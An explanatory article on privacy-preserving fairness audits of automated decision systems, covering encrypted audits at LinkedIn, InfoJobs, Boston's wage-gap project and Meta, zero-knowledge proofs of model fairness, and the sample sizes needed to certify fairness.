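About 6% of LinkedIn's American members have told the company their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. Osoba and colleagues could not rely on these members alone because they differ from the rest. About 35% of white respondents and 33% of Black respondents hold senior jobs, compared with an estimated 23% and 22% of white and Black members overall. With a statistical correction, the team could find the right direction of a disparity but not its size, and they would have had to recalibrate the correction for every system. LinkedIn therefore estimates race from surnames and postcodes with BISG and adds the survey answers where it has them.

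Two teams carry out the audit. The responsible-AI team has the race estimates, and the product team has the results of the system under test. A measurement goes as follows:

1. The responsible-AI team makes a table with each member's ID and six probabilities, one for each racial or ethnic category. It encrypts both, sends them to the product team and deletes the readable table.
2. The product team encrypts the IDs a second time with its own key, shuffles the rows and sends them back.
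3. The product team also sends its own table of encrypted IDs and encrypted results. A result might be 1 if the system wrongly flagged a member and 0 otherwise.
4. The responsible-AI team adds its layer of encryption to these IDs, matches the two tables and deletes the IDs.
5. It decrypts the probabilities, which no longer have IDs attached, and uses them as weights to add up the encrypted results for each group.
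6. The product team decrypts the totals and divides them to get each group's rate.

The software creates new keys for every run, keeps them only in memory and destroys them afterwards. Someone who later breaks into either team's storage will therefore find no keys to earlier audits.

Before step 6, the responsible-AI team multiplies both totals for a group by the same random number, which is meant to let the product team see the rate but not the totals. If the totals are 141 and 401 and the random number is 37, the product team receives 5,217 and 14,837, which give the same rate of 35.2%. But anyone can reduce 5,217/14,837 to 141/401, so multiplying hides little unless the original totals share a large factor. If the audit runs again, exact totals make it easier to work out what one person contributed.

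LinkedIn adds noise to the survey answers to guard against such comparisons. With ε = 4.5, the software replaces 5.26% of answers with another category at random. This is weak protection by itself, since a recorded answer can still be about 90 times as likely under one true category as under another. The noise affects small groups most. If 2% of respondents belong to a group, about 35% of the records with that group's label after randomisation will come from people outside it. The software also blurs very high probabilities so that survey answers don't stand out among the estimates.

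Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that an ε of 4.5 is high and argue that the encryption, deletion and internal rules make up for it. But their rules forbid storing the altered answers, which suggests that each run draws new noise. If so, two runs give a combined ε of 9.

### What LinkedIn found

The team first tested the method on 40,000 synthetic ranked lists with known differences between neighbouring ranks. The encrypted results were within 0.0003 of the true values, so the encryption barely affects the arithmetic. But the test provides little evidence about the quality of the race estimates, because the synthetic results were unrelated to race by design.

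To measure statistical uncertainty, the responsible-AI team draws 1,000 random samples of rows from the matched table, with repeats allowed, and computes encrypted totals for each sample. The product team decrypts the totals and uses the spread of each group's 1,000 rates to calculate a confidence interval. LinkedIn counts a disparity as significant if the groups' intervals do not all overlap.

In the first real measurement, the team tested a system that ranks members by comparing people next to each other in the ranking. If, for example, Black members regularly turned out to be better matches than the white members ranked just above them, the system would be ranking Black members too low. To have enough data, the team combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group and everyone else into another. They found no significant sign of unfair ranking in the top six places.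 Combining the groups could hide a disparity, though, for example if the system ranked Black members too low and Hispanic members too high.

The other measurement was of a system that recommends items to members, apparently job adverts. The team compared the quality of its recommendations across all six categories and again found no significant difference. But every group's score was less than 80% of the average for the full test data, which could not happen if the people in the audit were typical of the system's users. The researchers think this most likely happened because they had to leave people out. BISG works only for the United States, and the audit also excluded residents of some states, which the paper does not name, because of local privacy laws.

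These results are reassuring but fairly weak evidence of fairness. When two groups' rates are equally precise, their 95% intervals overlap until the rates differ by about 3.9 standard errors of either rate, whereas an ordinary test would flag a difference of 2.8. The intervals also ignore errors in the race estimates. Many members' race is hard to infer from their names and postcodes, so they count almost equally towards every group, which pushes the measured disparities towards zero.

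Testing was harder than building the cryptography. It cost at least ten times as much as testing comparable software run by a single party, because many bugs appeared only when the two teams' programs exchanged data.

### What does it help to split data within one company?

Both teams work for LinkedIn, and their programs run on the same computer cluster and exchange files through the same storage system. Senior management could order them to combine their data, or could skip the protocol, since LinkedIn has its members' names and locations and the census tables are public.

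The design therefore doesn't protect members from LinkedIn as a company, but it does protect them from a product engineer who is curious about someone's race or wants to use the estimates to target adverts. It also leaves no lasting file of members' estimated races for a thief to steal, a court to demand or another department to use for something else. These are real benefits, as Andrus and Villeneuve's warnings about such files suggest. An outside auditor would add protection against the company, but the company would have to let the auditor take part in each run.

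### The InfoJobs trial

He and colleagues designed their audit for two organisations, the employer and an independent third party that asks candidates for their group labels after the hiring decision. The third party's page identifies candidates only by a code number. It splits each answer into two shares, one for each organisation to use in the joint computation, and deletes the original. The employer also receives a dummy share for everyone who declines, so it cannot tell who took part.

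InfoJobs, which has over 10 million candidates and 60,000 active companies, tested only part of this. The test ran for 46 minutes and covered applications that 687,638 people made for 8,429 job offers in the first half of 2024.

For labels, InfoJobs used the age and gender that real candidates had already chosen to give on the platform, neither of which is a special category of data under the GDPR. The company also acted as the third party, so the trial tested only the computation and the software around it. It did not test whether rejected candidates would give their ethnicity to a stranger, which is the most doubtful part of the plan.

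Staff can check the results daily on a dashboard, which compares each job offer with similar jobs, the company's other offers and the whole platform. In one example, women make up 39.39% of an offer's candidates, compared with 35.09% for similar jobs and 43.30% across the platform.

Exact daily figures for single job offers could undo some of the secrecy. For example, 13 women among 33 candidates make a share of 39.39%. If one more person joins the pool and the women's share rises to 41.18%, that person is a woman. If it drops to 38.24% while the men's share rises, the person is a man. If both shares fall, or neither changes, the person declined to answer, which the dummy values were supposed to hide. Employers often know a candidate's gender anyway, but the same dashboard would be risky for religion or ethnicity. He and colleagues recommend a minimum number of candidates to make the statistics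 reliable, but as the previous section showed, a minimum size does not stop this kind of attack.

A data scientist needed about five months to build the system, with help from other staff. Most of that time went into combining data from different sources, precomputing results and improving the dashboard. Staff found the results hard to interpret. The company could not use the dashboard for automatic warnings because it was unclear how large a disparity should trigger one, and EU discrimination law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. He and colleagues do not report what disparities the dashboard found in hiring.

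### A decade of wage data in Boston

The Boston measurement concerns pay rather than an automated system, but it has run longer than the others and involves truly separate organisations. The Boston Women's Workforce Council (BWWC), a partnership between the mayor's office and local employers, wanted to combine payroll data to measure gender and racial pay gaps. Employers supported the idea but worried that sharing the data would expose them to lawsuits. Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues (2024), in *PETs in Practice*, report that the outside organisations the council asked to hold the data had the same worry. Boston University offered to do the calculation without seeing any employer's figures.

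Each employer enters its totals in an online spreadsheet, which disguises them with random numbers. The university receives the disguised totals, and the council receives the random numbers and adds them up. Lapets, Jansen and colleagues explain in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* that this keeps the figures secret as long as the university and the council do not collude. They considered that assumption reasonable because neither has an incentive to cheat. Himmelsbach and colleagues add that collusion would damage both organisations' reputations and expose them to legal claims. But Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) describes the council as "an organization housed at BU", so the two are less independent than the design suggests, though employers evidently still trust them.

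The project took two years to launch, largely because the university had to explain the method to employers and earn their trust. The university chose a simple protocol, partly because managers could understand it. The protocol protects against participants who follow its rules but try to learn others' data, but not against participants who break the rules.

Varia (2018) counted 69 employers in the 2016 round and 114 in 2017. The table below combines those figures with results from the Boston Women's Workforce Council's *2023 Annual Report* and the university. The gap is how much less women earn on average for each dollar men earn.

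| Round | Employees covered | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 113,000 | 24 cents |
| 2017 | 166,705 | 23 cents |
| 2019 | 136,437 | 30 cents |
| 2021 | about 156,000 | 30 cents |
| 2023 | 165,475 | 21 cents |
| 2025 | 125,000 | 12 cents |

The gender gap has more than halved since 2021, but the racial gap grew from 24 cents to 31 over the same period. Both trends are hard to interpret. Participation is voluntary, and the council warns that only high-level comparisons between years are possible because the employers vary. In 2023, eight healthcare organisations supplied half of all the records, so one large hospital joining or leaving could change the result. The comparison group may also have changed, because the council's summary of the 2019 round, BWWC (2019), measured the gap against white men's pay, while the 2023 report measured it against the pay of all men.

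The gap narrowed partly because men's pay fell. Between 2021 and 2023, women's average base pay rose from $85,041 to $90,302, while men's fell from $121,859 to $114,368. If men's pay had stayed the same, the gap would have shrunk to 26 cents instead of 21. Between 2023 and 2025, women's pay hardly changed and men's fell again. A sociologist who analysed the results said that the reasons could not be determined from the data.

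An analyst with the original payroll records would probably start with only the employers that took part in both rounds. In Boston, where analysts do not see those records, the parties have to agree on every calculation before a session opens and, according to Himmelsbach and colleagues, cannot change it afterwards. The lack of access also makes mistakes hard to fix. Employers can resubmit a faulty spreadsheet while the session is open, usually for two weeks, but Lapets and colleagues warn that correcting an error later is often impossible. When they used the software to measure companies' spending with minority-owned suppliers, it failed for one participant because the form did not accept numbers above about 4.3 billion.

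The council also limits what it publishes, because a result for very few employers could expose one of them. In 2023 it reported on an industry only if at least eight of its organisations had sent data. By 2025 the minimum was five, according to *Gender wage gap decreases by 43% in Greater Boston, but it’s complicated* (2025). The lower minimum allows results for more industries but makes it easier for a few employers to pool their own figures and work out a competitor's.

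Some employers do not take part even though their data would stay secret. More than 250 had signed the council's pledge by 2023, but only 103 sent data that year, and 101 did in 2025. The employers that take part have an advantage over the credit-card company in earlier sections, because they already hold the group labels. The council asks for data in much the same form as the federal staff report that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission now proposes to abolish. Encryption will not replace those records if employers stop keeping them.

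### Meta's housing ads

Advertisers on Facebook choose who may see an ad, but Meta's software selects which of those people see it. A group might make up 40% of the people eligible to see an ad for a flat but only 25% of those who see it. The US Justice Department accused Meta of discrimination in how it delivered housing ads, and the two sides settled in June 2022. Under the settlement, Meta had to build a system to measure such differences between eligible and actual viewers and reduce them while an ad is still running. Meta started using this Variance Reduction System for housing ads in January 2023.

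Osoba and colleagues note that Meta's system also estimates race with BISG and relies on outside organisations to help with the measurement. The system has to add noise to the totals because it measures the same ad's audience repeatedly, and exact totals could reveal the estimated race of the latest viewers.

The settlement also required an outside reviewer to check Meta's compliance and placed the system under court supervision until June 2026. LinkedIn, InfoJobs and the Boston employers took part voluntarily, so Meta is the only one of the four that was required, for a limited time, to measure its disparities and act on them.

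### Who could have cheated, and what changed?

| | Who could have falsified the result | Who received it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | either team | the product team and LinkedIn's AI governance staff | no reported change, as both systems passed |
| InfoJobs | InfoJobs, which held all the data | InfoJobs staff | no reported change to hiring |
| Boston | any employer, the university or the council | the public, plus a private ranking for each employer | a state law and some employers' policies |
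| Meta | Meta, subject to outside review | Meta, the reviewer and the Justice Department | the delivery of housing ads |

The Boston project had the clearest effect on public policy. Massachusetts passed a law in 2024 that requires employers with at least 100 workers to submit pay data, and the state chose Boston University to build the system for combining the data. Boston University's *From Data to Policy* (2025) identifies the law as the Frances Perkins Workplace Equity Act. Himmelsbach and colleagues also credit the project with inspiring a federal law on government data, but that is harder to believe because the project measured pay in only one city. Whether the project reduced any pay gap is unknown. Employers that sign the council's pledge agree to look for pay gaps and fix them, but nobody has compared these employers with similar ones that did not sign.

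Each employer in Boston learns how it ranks against the others, but not who they are. The public sees only the combined figures, so an employer with a large gap faces no outside pressure to reduce it. This confidentiality is also why many employers are willing to take part. A regulator investigating one lender would instead need an arrangement that identifies the lender while keeping the applicants anonymous.

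Meta's system has the most direct effect on the people it measures, because each measurement feeds into the delivery of the ad. At LinkedIn and InfoJobs, someone has to read the result and decide whether to act. LinkedIn has published two measurements, both favourable, and does not say how many others it has made. Encryption does not stop a company that audits itself from choosing which systems to test and which results to publish.

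Cheating is also easy when no one else can read the data. LinkedIn's product team calculates each member's result before encrypting it. If the team used results from a fairer version of its ranking model than the one it runs for members, the responsible-AI team would receive valid encrypted numbers and could not detect the substitution.

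## What does a zero-knowledge proof of fairness prove?

Multiparty computation requires the lender and another organisation to compute together, and the forms that need less computation rely on both following the rules. With a zero-knowledge proof, the lender does the whole calculation itself and gives the auditor evidence that the result is correct. The auditor can check this evidence without seeing the model. The lender can't fake the calculation, but it may still be able to choose the calculation and the data.

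### Fixing the model with a commitment

The lender first commits to its model by combining the model's weights with a random number and publishing the result. *FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes the two properties this commitment needs. It must be hiding, which means it reveals nothing about the weights, and binding, which means the lender cannot later pass off different weights as the ones it committed to.

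Suppose the model has a single weight w, a whole number from 0 to 10. The lender picks a random number r and publishes the commitment 2ʷ × 3ʳ modulo 23. With w = 4 and r = 6, the commitment is 3. The auditor can't work out the weight from this, because every possible weight gives 3 with some value of r. A weight of 5, for example, gives 3 with r = 10. To claim later that the weight was 5, the lender would have to find that 10, which is easy here but infeasible when the modulus has hundreds of digits.

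### Proving something without showing it

The lender can prove that it knows the numbers behind the commitment as follows:

1. The lender picks two more random numbers, say 7 and 2, and commits to them in the same way. The new commitment is 2⁷ × 3², which is 2 modulo 23.
2. The auditor picks a random number from 0 to 10, say 3.
3. The lender multiplies its weight by the auditor's number and adds the 7, which gives 4 × 3 + 7 = 19, or 8 modulo 11. In the same way, it computes 6 × 3 + 2 = 20, or 9 modulo 11. It sends the 8 and the 9.
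4. The auditor computes 2⁸ × 3⁹, which is 8 modulo 23. It then multiplies the new commitment, 2, by the cube of the original one, 3³. This is also 8, so the auditor accepts.

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) lists three properties such a proof must have. Completeness means an honest lender can always convince the auditor. Soundness means a cheating lender can almost never convince the auditor of a false statement. In this example, a lender that doesn't know the numbers can prepare an answer to only one of the auditor's eleven possible choices. With the far larger number of choices used in practice, its chance of success is negligible. Zero knowledge means the auditor learns nothing except that the statement is true. The answer 8 doesn't reveal the weight, because a weight of 5 and a random number of 4 would also have given 8.

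Similar exchanges can prove that one committed number is the sum or product of two others. The lender can also derive the auditor's choice from a hash of the earlier messages, which turns the exchange into a file that anyone can check later.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose the lender wants to prove that the gap in approval rates among its 1,000 applicants is at most 5 points. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, describe a procedure for this:

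1. The lender commits to its model and to the applicants' data.
2. For each applicant, it commits to the decision and proves that the model produces it. If the model adds up weighted inputs, this takes one multiplication per input and a comparison with the cut-off. For an approval, the lender proves that the score minus the cut-off lies between 0 and, say, 50. A score of 58 with a cut-off of 60 would give −2, which is 99 modulo 101 and fails the test.
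3. It uses the group labels to count applicants and approvals in each group. The counts remain committed, so the auditor cannot read them.
4. It proves that the counts meet the limit.

The limit has to be a statement about whole numbers. If c is the number of approvals in a group and N the number of applicants, a gap of at most 5 points means that

20 × |c_A × N_B − c_B × N_A| ≤ N_A × N_B

For the lender's current model, the left side is 720,000 and the right side is 240,000, so the lender cannot produce a valid proof. If a revised model approves 180 people in group B instead of 140, both sides are 240,000 and the lender passes. The auditor learns that the gap is no more than 5 points, but not how large it is.

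### The lender still needs the labels

This procedure hides the model from the auditor, but the lender still needs the group labels, because whoever makes a proof has to know all the numbers in it. In OATH, the lender receives each applicant's group as part of the application. A mortgage lender could therefore use OATH to check for racial disparities, but a credit-card company could not, because it doesn't have applicants' race.

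The auditor may see the group labels too, because OATH lets either the auditor or the lender supply the data for certifying the model. If the auditor supplies the data, both sides know each person's group. If the lender supplies it, the lender can keep the records secret, but it can also pick applicants on whom its model looks fair.

OATH normally closes the gap by giving each group its own cut-off. An American lender that did this by race would almost certainly break the law. The proof works just as well with a single cut-off, but then the lender has to find another way to reduce the gap.

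### Checking the decisions people received

A lender could certify one model and use another, so OATH includes a later audit of real decisions. When an applicant gets a decision, their device sends the auditor a hash of the application and the decision. In the audit, the lender proves that the gap across all its decisions is within the limit. For a random sample from each group, it also proves that the certified model made each decision and that each record matches its hash.

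If cheating changes the measured gap by d, and the auditor checks n people in each group, the chance of catching the lender is at least

1 − (1 − d/2)ⁿ

To make a gap of 15 percentage points look like 5, the lender has to shift it by 10 points. Checking 100 people in each group would catch that shift at least 99.4% of the time. Smaller shifts need larger samples. Franzese and colleagues check 3,800 people per group, which would catch a shift of a quarter of a point at least 99.1% of the time.

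The guarantee assumes that applicants give truthful information and do not collude with the lender. It covers the decisions in the audit. The next section discusses whether it extends to later applicants.

### A test on real mortgage data

In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) applied the direct approach to American mortgage applications from 2022. Their model was a logistic regression with four inputs: income, loan amount and two measures of debt. They proved the gap between white and non-white applicants for 32,768 applications in 32 batches, and each proof took less than four seconds. The result was within 0.3 percentage points of the gap in the full test data.

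The software at first treated a placeholder code in the data as an ordinary number, which distorted the measured gap. The team noticed because the error also made a proof fail. If the proof had gone through, an auditor would have received a valid certificate for a meaningless figure. The team now requires the auditor to approve the rules for cleaning the data as well.

The prototype still has two weaknesses. It builds the model's weights into the proving software instead of publishing a separate commitment to them. And although a number chosen in advance determines which applications go into the sample, nothing fixes the pool they come from, so a lender could remove unfavorable cases before the draw.

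### FairZK's shortcut

Proving every decision separately becomes very slow for large neural networks. Franzese and colleagues estimate that OATH would need about 115 days to handle a million queries to a network with 42.5 million parameters, even though it proves only a sample of the answers. FairZK, the system by Zhang and colleagues, avoids running the model inside the proof. It uses the weights to calculate an upper bound on the gap. For this it needs two facts about each input: δ, the difference between the two groups' averages, and Δ, the furthest that anyone is from their own group's average. For a logistic regression with weights w, the bound is

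gap ≤ 0.25 × |Σ wᵢδᵢ| + 0.5 × Σ |wᵢ|Δᵢ

where 0.25 is the steepest slope of the model's S-shaped curve.

Suppose the lender's model gives northern applicants a score of 0.6 and southern ones 0.2. This corresponds to a weight of 1.79 on living in the north. In group A, 75% of applicants live in the north, compared with 37.5% in group B, so δ is 0.375. Southerners in group A are furthest from their group's average, so Δ is 0.75. The bound is 0.168 + 0.672 = 0.84, or 84 points, while the true gap in average scores is 15 points. The first term alone is close to the true gap. The second allows for the worst possible spread of individuals around the averages, and a single applicant with an extreme income could make it much larger.

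The lender therefore couldn't prove that its gap is below 20 points, even though it is. A provider with a fair model may fail such a test because the bound is loose, so an auditor should not treat the failure as evidence of discrimination. But the provider may still have to make its model less accurate to pass.

Zhang and colleagues' results show how serious this problem is. They tested 18 models, and every bound was above 100 points, the largest gap possible. Some examples from the Adult income dataset:

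| Model | True gap | Bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no fairness measures | 19.2 points | 1,032 points | 83.2% |
| Logistic regression, fairest version | 4.8 points | 117 points | 78.8% |
| Neural network, second version | 9.5 points | 5,699 points | 78.8% |
| Neural network, third version | 0.7 points | 5,479 points | 79.7% |

The team proposes using the bound as a relative score, for instance by comparing it with the scores of public models with the same architecture. Within each set of three models, those with lower scores did have smaller gaps. But the two neural networks in the table have almost the same score, although one gap is about 14 times as large as the other. FairZK's proof for a network with 47 million parameters, which took 343 seconds, establishes that such a score is correct, but not that the network's gap is below any useful limit.

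A provider also seems able to lower the score by shrinking all the model's weights, without changing any decisions. The fairness condition in *Blind Justice* has the same weakness.

FairZK has an advantage for a lender without labels, because another organisation can hold the applicants' data, commit to it and prove that it has calculated δ and Δ correctly. The lender then needs only these statistics. For small models, though, the shortcut saves little time. Zhang and colleagues' direct proof of every logistic-regression decision on the Adult data took 5.4 seconds. The shortcut saves the most time on large networks, where the bounds are also the loosest.

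### Certificates for individuals

FairProof, the system by Yadav and colleagues, concerns individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get the same decision. The model f is fair to an applicant x* within a distance ε if

d(x, x*) ≤ ε implies f(x) = f(x*)

for every possible applicant x. The distance d ignores the protected attribute, so two people who differ only in their group are at distance 0. Each applicant gets a certificate with a value of ε, and a larger value is better.

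Suppose a lender approves an applicant if 3u + 4v + 2z is at least 5, where u is income and v is savings, both on a standard scale, and z is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. An applicant with u = 1 and v = 2 would score 11 in group B and 13 in group A. Dividing the excess over 5 by √(3² + 4²) gives distances to the cut-off of 1.2 and 1.6, respectively. FairProof certifies the smaller distance, 1.2.

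Such a certificate gives no information about the disparity between groups. The lender in the earlier example uses only the applicant's district, so changing someone's group would never change the decision. Every applicant could get a certificate, and the gap would still be 15 points. A lender that rejected everybody would do even better on this test, because no change to an application would alter the outcome.

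The published algorithm may also miss cases where changing only an applicant's group changes the decision. An applicant with u = 1 and v = 0.25 has a total of 4 in group B and 6 in group A. The lender would reject this person in one group and approve them in the other, so ε should be 0. But the distance to the cut-off is 0.2 in both groups. The algorithm takes the smallest distance and doesn't compare the decisions, so it would apparently certify 0.2, and the proof would still be valid because it shows only that the provider followed the algorithm.

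A neural network with the common ReLU activation divides its inputs into many regions, and within each region it computes a weighted sum like the one above. FairProof starts in the applicant's region and works outwards until it reaches a point where the decision changes. It uses a lower bound on each distance to save time. The number of regions grows exponentially with network size, and Yadav and colleagues tested networks with only six to ten hidden neurons. The proof also reveals how many borders between regions the search crossed.

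*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster system, PANDA, which can handle 2.9 million parameters. It encloses each neuron's output between two straight lines. For example, if a ReLU neuron's input lies between −1 and 3, its output is 0 at one end and 3 at the other, and never rises above the line joining those points. The provider finds suitable lines outside the proof and then proves only that they are valid, which takes much less computation.

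PANDA starts with a fixed distance and tries to prove that no change to the input within that distance alters the decision. As with FairZK, a failed attempt does not show that the claim is false. Most of the tests checked whether small changes to an image or text altered its classification, and the only fairness benchmark was a single query to one of FairProof's tiny networks. The code uses versions of its cryptographic tools that are not zero-knowledge. Zhong and colleagues expect zero-knowledge versions to slow proving by only a small factor.

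### Proving that the training was fair

Confidential-PROFITT, an earlier system by Shamsabadi and colleagues, covers how a provider trains a model, not what the model decides. It works for decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, and for random forests, which combine many such trees. The provider proves that it used a particular training algorithm, which restricts the questions to make the tree fairer. In the lender's case, the algorithm might rule out a question about the district because the answer separates the two groups.

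Franzese and colleagues report that the proof takes 0.0005 seconds per client query when the time for the one-off proof is spread over all queries. They also note that a dishonest provider can invent an easy dataset on which the tree meets the fairness conditions. The proof is then valid, but the tree may not meet those conditions for real applicants. Proofs of training have this limit in general. *ZKBoost* (2026), which proves the training of another popular kind of tree model, defines such a proof as showing that the provider knows a dataset from which the stated algorithm produces the model, but the provider could have made up that dataset.

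### A tally that anyone can check

*Verifiable Fairness* (Toreini, Mehrnezhad and Van Moorsel, 2023) leaves the model out of the proof. For each person, the provider encrypts whether they belong to the protected group, their true outcome and the model's prediction. An outside service calculates the fairness measure from these records and publishes the encrypted table so anyone can check the result.

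The method comes from electronic voting. For each record, the provider chooses a secret number and multiplies it by the sum of the earlier secrets minus the sum of the later ones. With three records and the secrets 3, 5 and 2, the results are 3 × (−7) = −21, 5 × 1 = 5 and 2 × 8 = 16, which add up to 0. The provider uses these results to mask the records, so nobody can read an individual record, but the masks cancel out when someone combines the whole table.

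Each mask hides a number that stands for one of the eight possible combinations of the three facts. For 1,000 people, these numbers are 1, 1,024, 1,024² and so on, so their total contains a separate count for each combination, like the digits of an ordinary number. A zero-knowledge proof shows that each record contains one of the eight permitted numbers. Without it, the provider could count someone several times.

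The proof never involves the model, so the model's size makes no difference. It also means nothing ties the predictions to a model. Toreini and colleagues assume that the provider reports the predictions honestly. If the lender recorded 60 of group B's rejections as approvals, everyone could verify that the reported gap was zero. Toreini and colleagues suggest that the true outcomes could come from another source, which would make cheating harder.

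### What the proofs cost

| System | What the test covered | Time to make the proof | Proof size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OATH | logistic regression, 7,600 decisions checked | about 83 minutes | 115–123 MB | gap is within the limit, barring small undetected changes |
| FairZK | neural network, 47 million parameters | 343 seconds | 1,175 MB | relative score only |
| FairProof | neural networks with up to 10 hidden neurons, one applicant | 1.2–4.9 minutes | 43.5 KB for one credit model | lower bound on ε |
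| PANDA | neural networks, 2.9 million parameters, one input | 3.8–5.6 minutes | 17–32 MB | no change of decision within a set distance |

The teams used different computers, so only large differences in time mean much. The proof size for OATH comes from Zhang and colleagues, who rebuilt OATH's proofs of individual decisions with their own faster tools. The rebuilt proofs took a second or less. The original version of OATH spends most of its 83 minutes matching records to the hashes that applicants sent.

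FairProof and PANDA need a new proof for every applicant. At FairProof's speed, certifying all 1,000 of the lender's applicants would take 20 to 82 hours. Checking is much quicker than proving. PANDA's largest proofs take 10 to 14 seconds to check, and FairZK's takes 16. Anyone can check proofs from these three systems later, but only the auditor who took part can verify OATH's.

None of these tests involved a language model, where scale creates further problems. Many lenders use simple scoring models, for which a direct proof of the actual gap already takes only seconds or minutes, so they have little reason to offer an auditor a loose bound instead.

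## Does a certificate hold for the model and the people it meets after the audit?

Suppose the lender revises its model and proves in zero knowledge that the gap in approval rates on an audit set is at most 5 points. The proof shows only that the committed model met the limit for the people in that set. A regulator cares most about whether the model will meet the limit for next year's applicants and whether the lender will use this model to decide their applications, and each of these claims needs separate evidence.

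A provider that knows the audit set before it settles on a model can pass the audit without meeting the standard for people outside that set. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) looked for this weakness in nine published schemes and found six at least partly exposed. Three of the six, including Confidential-PROFITT and P2NIA, rely on data that the provider chooses. Nicolas Papernot, one of the critics, helped design two of these. The other three prove a model's accuracy but don't specify when the provider sees the audit set, and their designers suggest using public datasets, which any provider can get in advance.

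The nine schemes are examples, so six out of nine is not an estimate for the whole field. Luck and colleagues also stress that the cryptography is not broken. Each proof still establishes its exact claim about one set of data.

FairProof avoids the problem because it certifies each applicant's decision separately and has no audit set. OATH, by Franzese and colleagues, avoids it by later checking the decisions real applicants received. In the remaining scheme, by Kang and colleagues, the provider commits to its model before the client reveals the test data. Both sides also deposit money, and the provider loses its deposit if it can't prove the accuracy it promised. Even these three schemes give guarantees only about the cases they check.

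### Commit, sample, prove

Luck and colleagues define a certificate that covers a whole population. The parties agree on a limit and a margin. With high probability, the audit must pass a model that meets the limit in the population and fail one that misses it by more than the margin. The margin is necessary because the auditor sees only a sample.

The procedure has three steps:

1. The lender commits to its model.
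2. The auditor draws fresh cases at random from the population and sends them to the lender.
3. The lender proves that the committed model meets the standard on these cases.

The lender must fix its model before the cases are drawn. The cases are then independent of the model, so the auditor can calculate how far the sample is likely to differ from the population, as in an opinion poll. If the auditor sends the cases before the lender commits, this calculation no longer applies, even though the proof in step 3 is just as valid.

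Luck and colleagues prove that the procedure works with any secure commitment and any secure zero-knowledge proof. Changing the order of events can therefore repair the three exposed accuracy schemes. Confidential-PROFITT would need more work, because it also checks fairness at points inside the decision tree. Proofs about how a provider trained its model have no ready solution, because the provider necessarily supplies the training data. The people in the data could sign their own records, but nobody has yet shown how to do this efficiently and securely.

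As in OATH, the lender needs the group label of each case to prove anything about the gap. A lender without labels could prove each decision separately while the auditor keeps the labels and computes the gap. But the auditor would then see thousands of the model's decisions instead of a single verdict.

### How many people does the auditor need?

Luck and colleagues calculate the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality. For a random sample of n cases, it limits the chance that a measured rate is off by δ or more:

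P(|measured rate − true rate| ≥ δ) ≤ 2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.02, the right side is 2e⁻⁸, or about 0.0007. Suppose the standard is an error rate of at most 10%. The auditor passes every model with up to 12% errors in the sample, so a model that just meets the standard is unlikely to fail by chance. A pass certifies that the true error rate is at most 14%.

Measuring a gap between two groups takes more data because both estimated rates can be wrong. The chance of a misleading result is at most 4e^(−2nδ²), where n is now the size of the smaller group. To measure the gap to within 5 points, the auditor needs each rate to within 2.5 points, so δ is 0.025. Keeping the chance of error below 0.001 takes about 6,640 people in each group.

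Even this gives a fairly weak certificate. If the limit is a gap of 5 points, the auditor passes any lender with a measured gap of up to 10 points, and a pass certifies only that the true gap is at most 15 points, which was the lender's gap before it revised the model. The auditor could require a measured gap of zero, which would certify a true gap of at most 5 points, but nearly every fair lender would fail.

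These are the numbers of fresh cases for several goals, all with a chance of error below 0.001:

| What the auditor wants to measure | Fresh cases needed |
|---|---|
| Error rate to within 2 points | 10,000 |
| Error rate to within 1 point | 40,000 |
| Approval gap to within 5 points | 6,640 in each group |
| Approval gap to within 2.5 points | 26,540 in each group |
| Approval gap to within 5 points, smaller group is 40% of applicants | 16,600 drawn at random |
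| Approval gap to within 5 points, smaller group is 1% of applicants | 664,000 drawn at random |

The lender in the example has only 1,000 applicants, 400 of them in group B. The same formula gives a margin of about 20 points for its gap, so at this level of confidence the auditor could not tell a 15-point gap from no gap.

Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it holds whatever the true rates are. For approval rates near 50% and 35%, the usual normal approximation gives the lender a margin of about 10 points, and it requires about 2,070 people per group for a 5-point margin. Even if a 5% chance of error is accepted, Hoeffding's inequality still requires about 3,510 people per group for the same margin.

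A cleverer protocol can't avoid this requirement either. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, study audits in which the provider helps but may lie. Let g be the distance between the claims an auditor must accept and those it must reject. They prove that the number of fresh cases must grow in proportion to 1/g², however many messages the two sides exchange, unless the rate being audited is close to 0 or 100%. Halving g therefore takes four times as many people. The provider can do most of the evaluation on these cases, because the auditor needs to check only a number proportional to 1/g. This helps when each check requires an expert's judgement, but the auditor still has to find all the people.

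When a group makes up 1% of the population, the main obstacle is finding its members. A bank with 100,000 applicants a year would take more than six years to reach 664,000 applicants. After one year it would have about 1,000 applicants from the group, enough to measure the gap to within about 13 points. An auditor that could recruit directly from the group would need only 6,640 members. But it would have to know who belongs to the group, and the people it recruits may differ from those who apply for loans.

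Equal opportunity requires larger samples because it counts only applicants who would repay. In the lending example, half of group B would repay, and they make up a fifth of all applicants, so a margin of 5 points requires a random sample of about 33,200 applicants.

These margins apply only to people the lender decides on later. If the parties count all 1,000 people it has already decided on, the 15-point gap is exact for that group.

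### Can the auditor use the same people again?

The lender sees the audit set in step 2, so that set no longer provides any guarantee for a later model. Certifying each new version takes another 13,280 people (6,640 from each group), and certifying ten versions in turn would take 132,800.

Measuring more gaps in the same model requires far fewer additional people. To measure ten gaps instead of one with the same overall confidence, an auditor needs about 8,480 people per group instead of 6,640, provided it chooses all ten measures before drawing the sample. Several auditors can also share a sample if they all examine the same committed model.

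Luck and colleagues see three ways to deal with the problem. Auditors can keep collecting fresh data, they can use multiparty computation to hide the audit set from the provider, as PrivFair does, or they can audit real decisions continuously. Hiding the audit set keeps it usable for longer, but every result still reveals a little about the people whose data it contains.

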